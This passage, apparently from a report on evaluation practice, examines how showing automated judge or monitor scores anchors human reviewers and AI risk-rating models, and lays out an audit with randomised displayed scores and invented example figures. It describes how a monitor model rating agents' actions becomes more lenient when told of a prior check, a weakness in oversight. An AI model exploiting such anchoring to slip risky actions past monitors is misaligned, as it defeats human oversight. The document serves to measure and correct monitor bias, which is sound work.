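The review process described in Datadog's *Annotation Queues* only partly protects reviewers from anchoring on automated scores. When a team creates a review queue from an experiment, the label fields start out blank, without the automated evaluator's values. But the review screen shows the evaluation results beside those fields, and Datadog instructs reviewers to look at them before choosing a label. Datadog lists checking the accuracy of judge models among the purposes of these reviews, and for that purpose the results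 should stay hidden until the reviewer has finished. The separate screen that compares final human scores with the automated ones would be a better place to show them.

Arklex, a platform for evaluating agents, hides reviewers' scores from each other with the stated aim of preventing anchoring bias. But it shows every reviewer the judge model's score, directly below the box for their own. It then measures how often the judge and reviewers agree, counting a difference of 1 point or less as agreement. Suppose the judge gives an answer 2 out of 5 and a reviewer would have given it 4. If seeing the judge's score moves the reviewer to 3, the platform records agreement instead of disagreement.

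Hiding the score may not be enough if reviewers can guess it from the queue. Datadog gives "Failed Evaluations Review - Q1 2026" as an example queue name, and LangChain suggests sending outputs that users have marked with a thumbs-down to a review queue. Reviewers who open these queues already know that a user or an evaluation rated the work poorly. Mixing in cases that passed and giving the queue a neutral name should reduce this problem, though this is an inference from the presence effects in judge models.

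None of this documentation covers whether an acting agent should see a monitor's score.

### An audit with random scores

A team can measure how much a displayed score influences its own model. Suppose the model rates the risk of agents' actions from 0 to 100, and the team has 200 past cases. The model rates every case three times, each time in a fresh context: once with no score, once with a score of 20 and once with a score of 80. The line containing the score should look exactly as it does in the real system. Every case gets both scores, so neither carries information about the case.

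Suppose these are the results (the figures are invented):

| Condition | Average rating |
|---|---|
| No score | 55 |
| Score of 20 | 41 |
| Score of 80 | 53 |

The anchoring index compares the two conditions with a score:

anchoring index = (53 − 41) ÷ (80 − 20) = 12 ÷ 60 = 0.2

Each extra point of displayed score raises the rating by 0.2 points. The presence effect compares the average of those two conditions with the condition without a score:

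presence effect = (41 + 53) ÷ 2 − 55 = 47 − 55 = −8

Showing any score lowers the rating, by 8 points on average. Even a score of 80, well above the model's own average of 55, lowers the rating slightly.

A pull towards the score can't explain most of this fall. If the model gave the score a weight of 0.2 and its own rating a weight of 0.8, its average rating would be 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 20 = 48 with the low score and 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 80 = 60 with the high one. Both actual averages are 7 points lower. Something else about the line must be making the model more lenient, perhaps the mention that another system has already checked the action. The team could test this by adding a condition that mentions an earlier check but gives no score.

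The team needs both figures because a remedy may change only one of them, as the warning did for GPT-4.1 in the relativity test. If a new instruction brought the average rating to 47 whichever score was in the context, the index would be 0, but the model would still rate risks 8 points below its unaided ratings.

Neither figure shows how many decisions change. Suppose the team investigates every action rated 50 or higher. If ratings fall by 14 points, an action that would have received 58 is no longer investigated, but one that would have received 90 still is. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in the average. If a score of 80 moves 14 cases above the threshold and 18 below it, 32 decisions change, but the number of investigations falls by 4.

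Some decisions would change even without a score, because a model may rate the same case differently on a second attempt. The team should therefore run the no-score condition twice. If 10 decisions differ between those two runs, roughly 22 of the 32 changes are due to the score.

Two hundred cases give a fairly precise result. If the difference between a case's ratings under the high and low scores has a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% interval for the average difference is about ±2.8 points, which would put the index between about 0.15 and 0.25. As in the prior-score experiment, rating the same cases many times does not replace having more cases.

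The same audit works for human reviewers with a few changes. People remember cases, so each reviewer should see a case in only one condition, chosen at random. The team should use closed cases, because a false score could cause harm in a live one, and should tell the reviewers afterwards that the scores were random.

Once the system is running, the team can also track how often its output exactly repeats a number from the context, as Yang recommends for error counts. This taklittle effort and needs no false scores, but it misses partial shifts toward a number, and a match may just mean that both evaluators were right.

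An index of 0.2 isn't necessarily a fault, because the real scores may deserve about that much weight. The team should test whether the real scores help by comparing the model's accuracy with and without them on cases with known outcomes. If the model is more accurate with the scores, withholding them would make its decisions worse, even though the audit found an index above zero.
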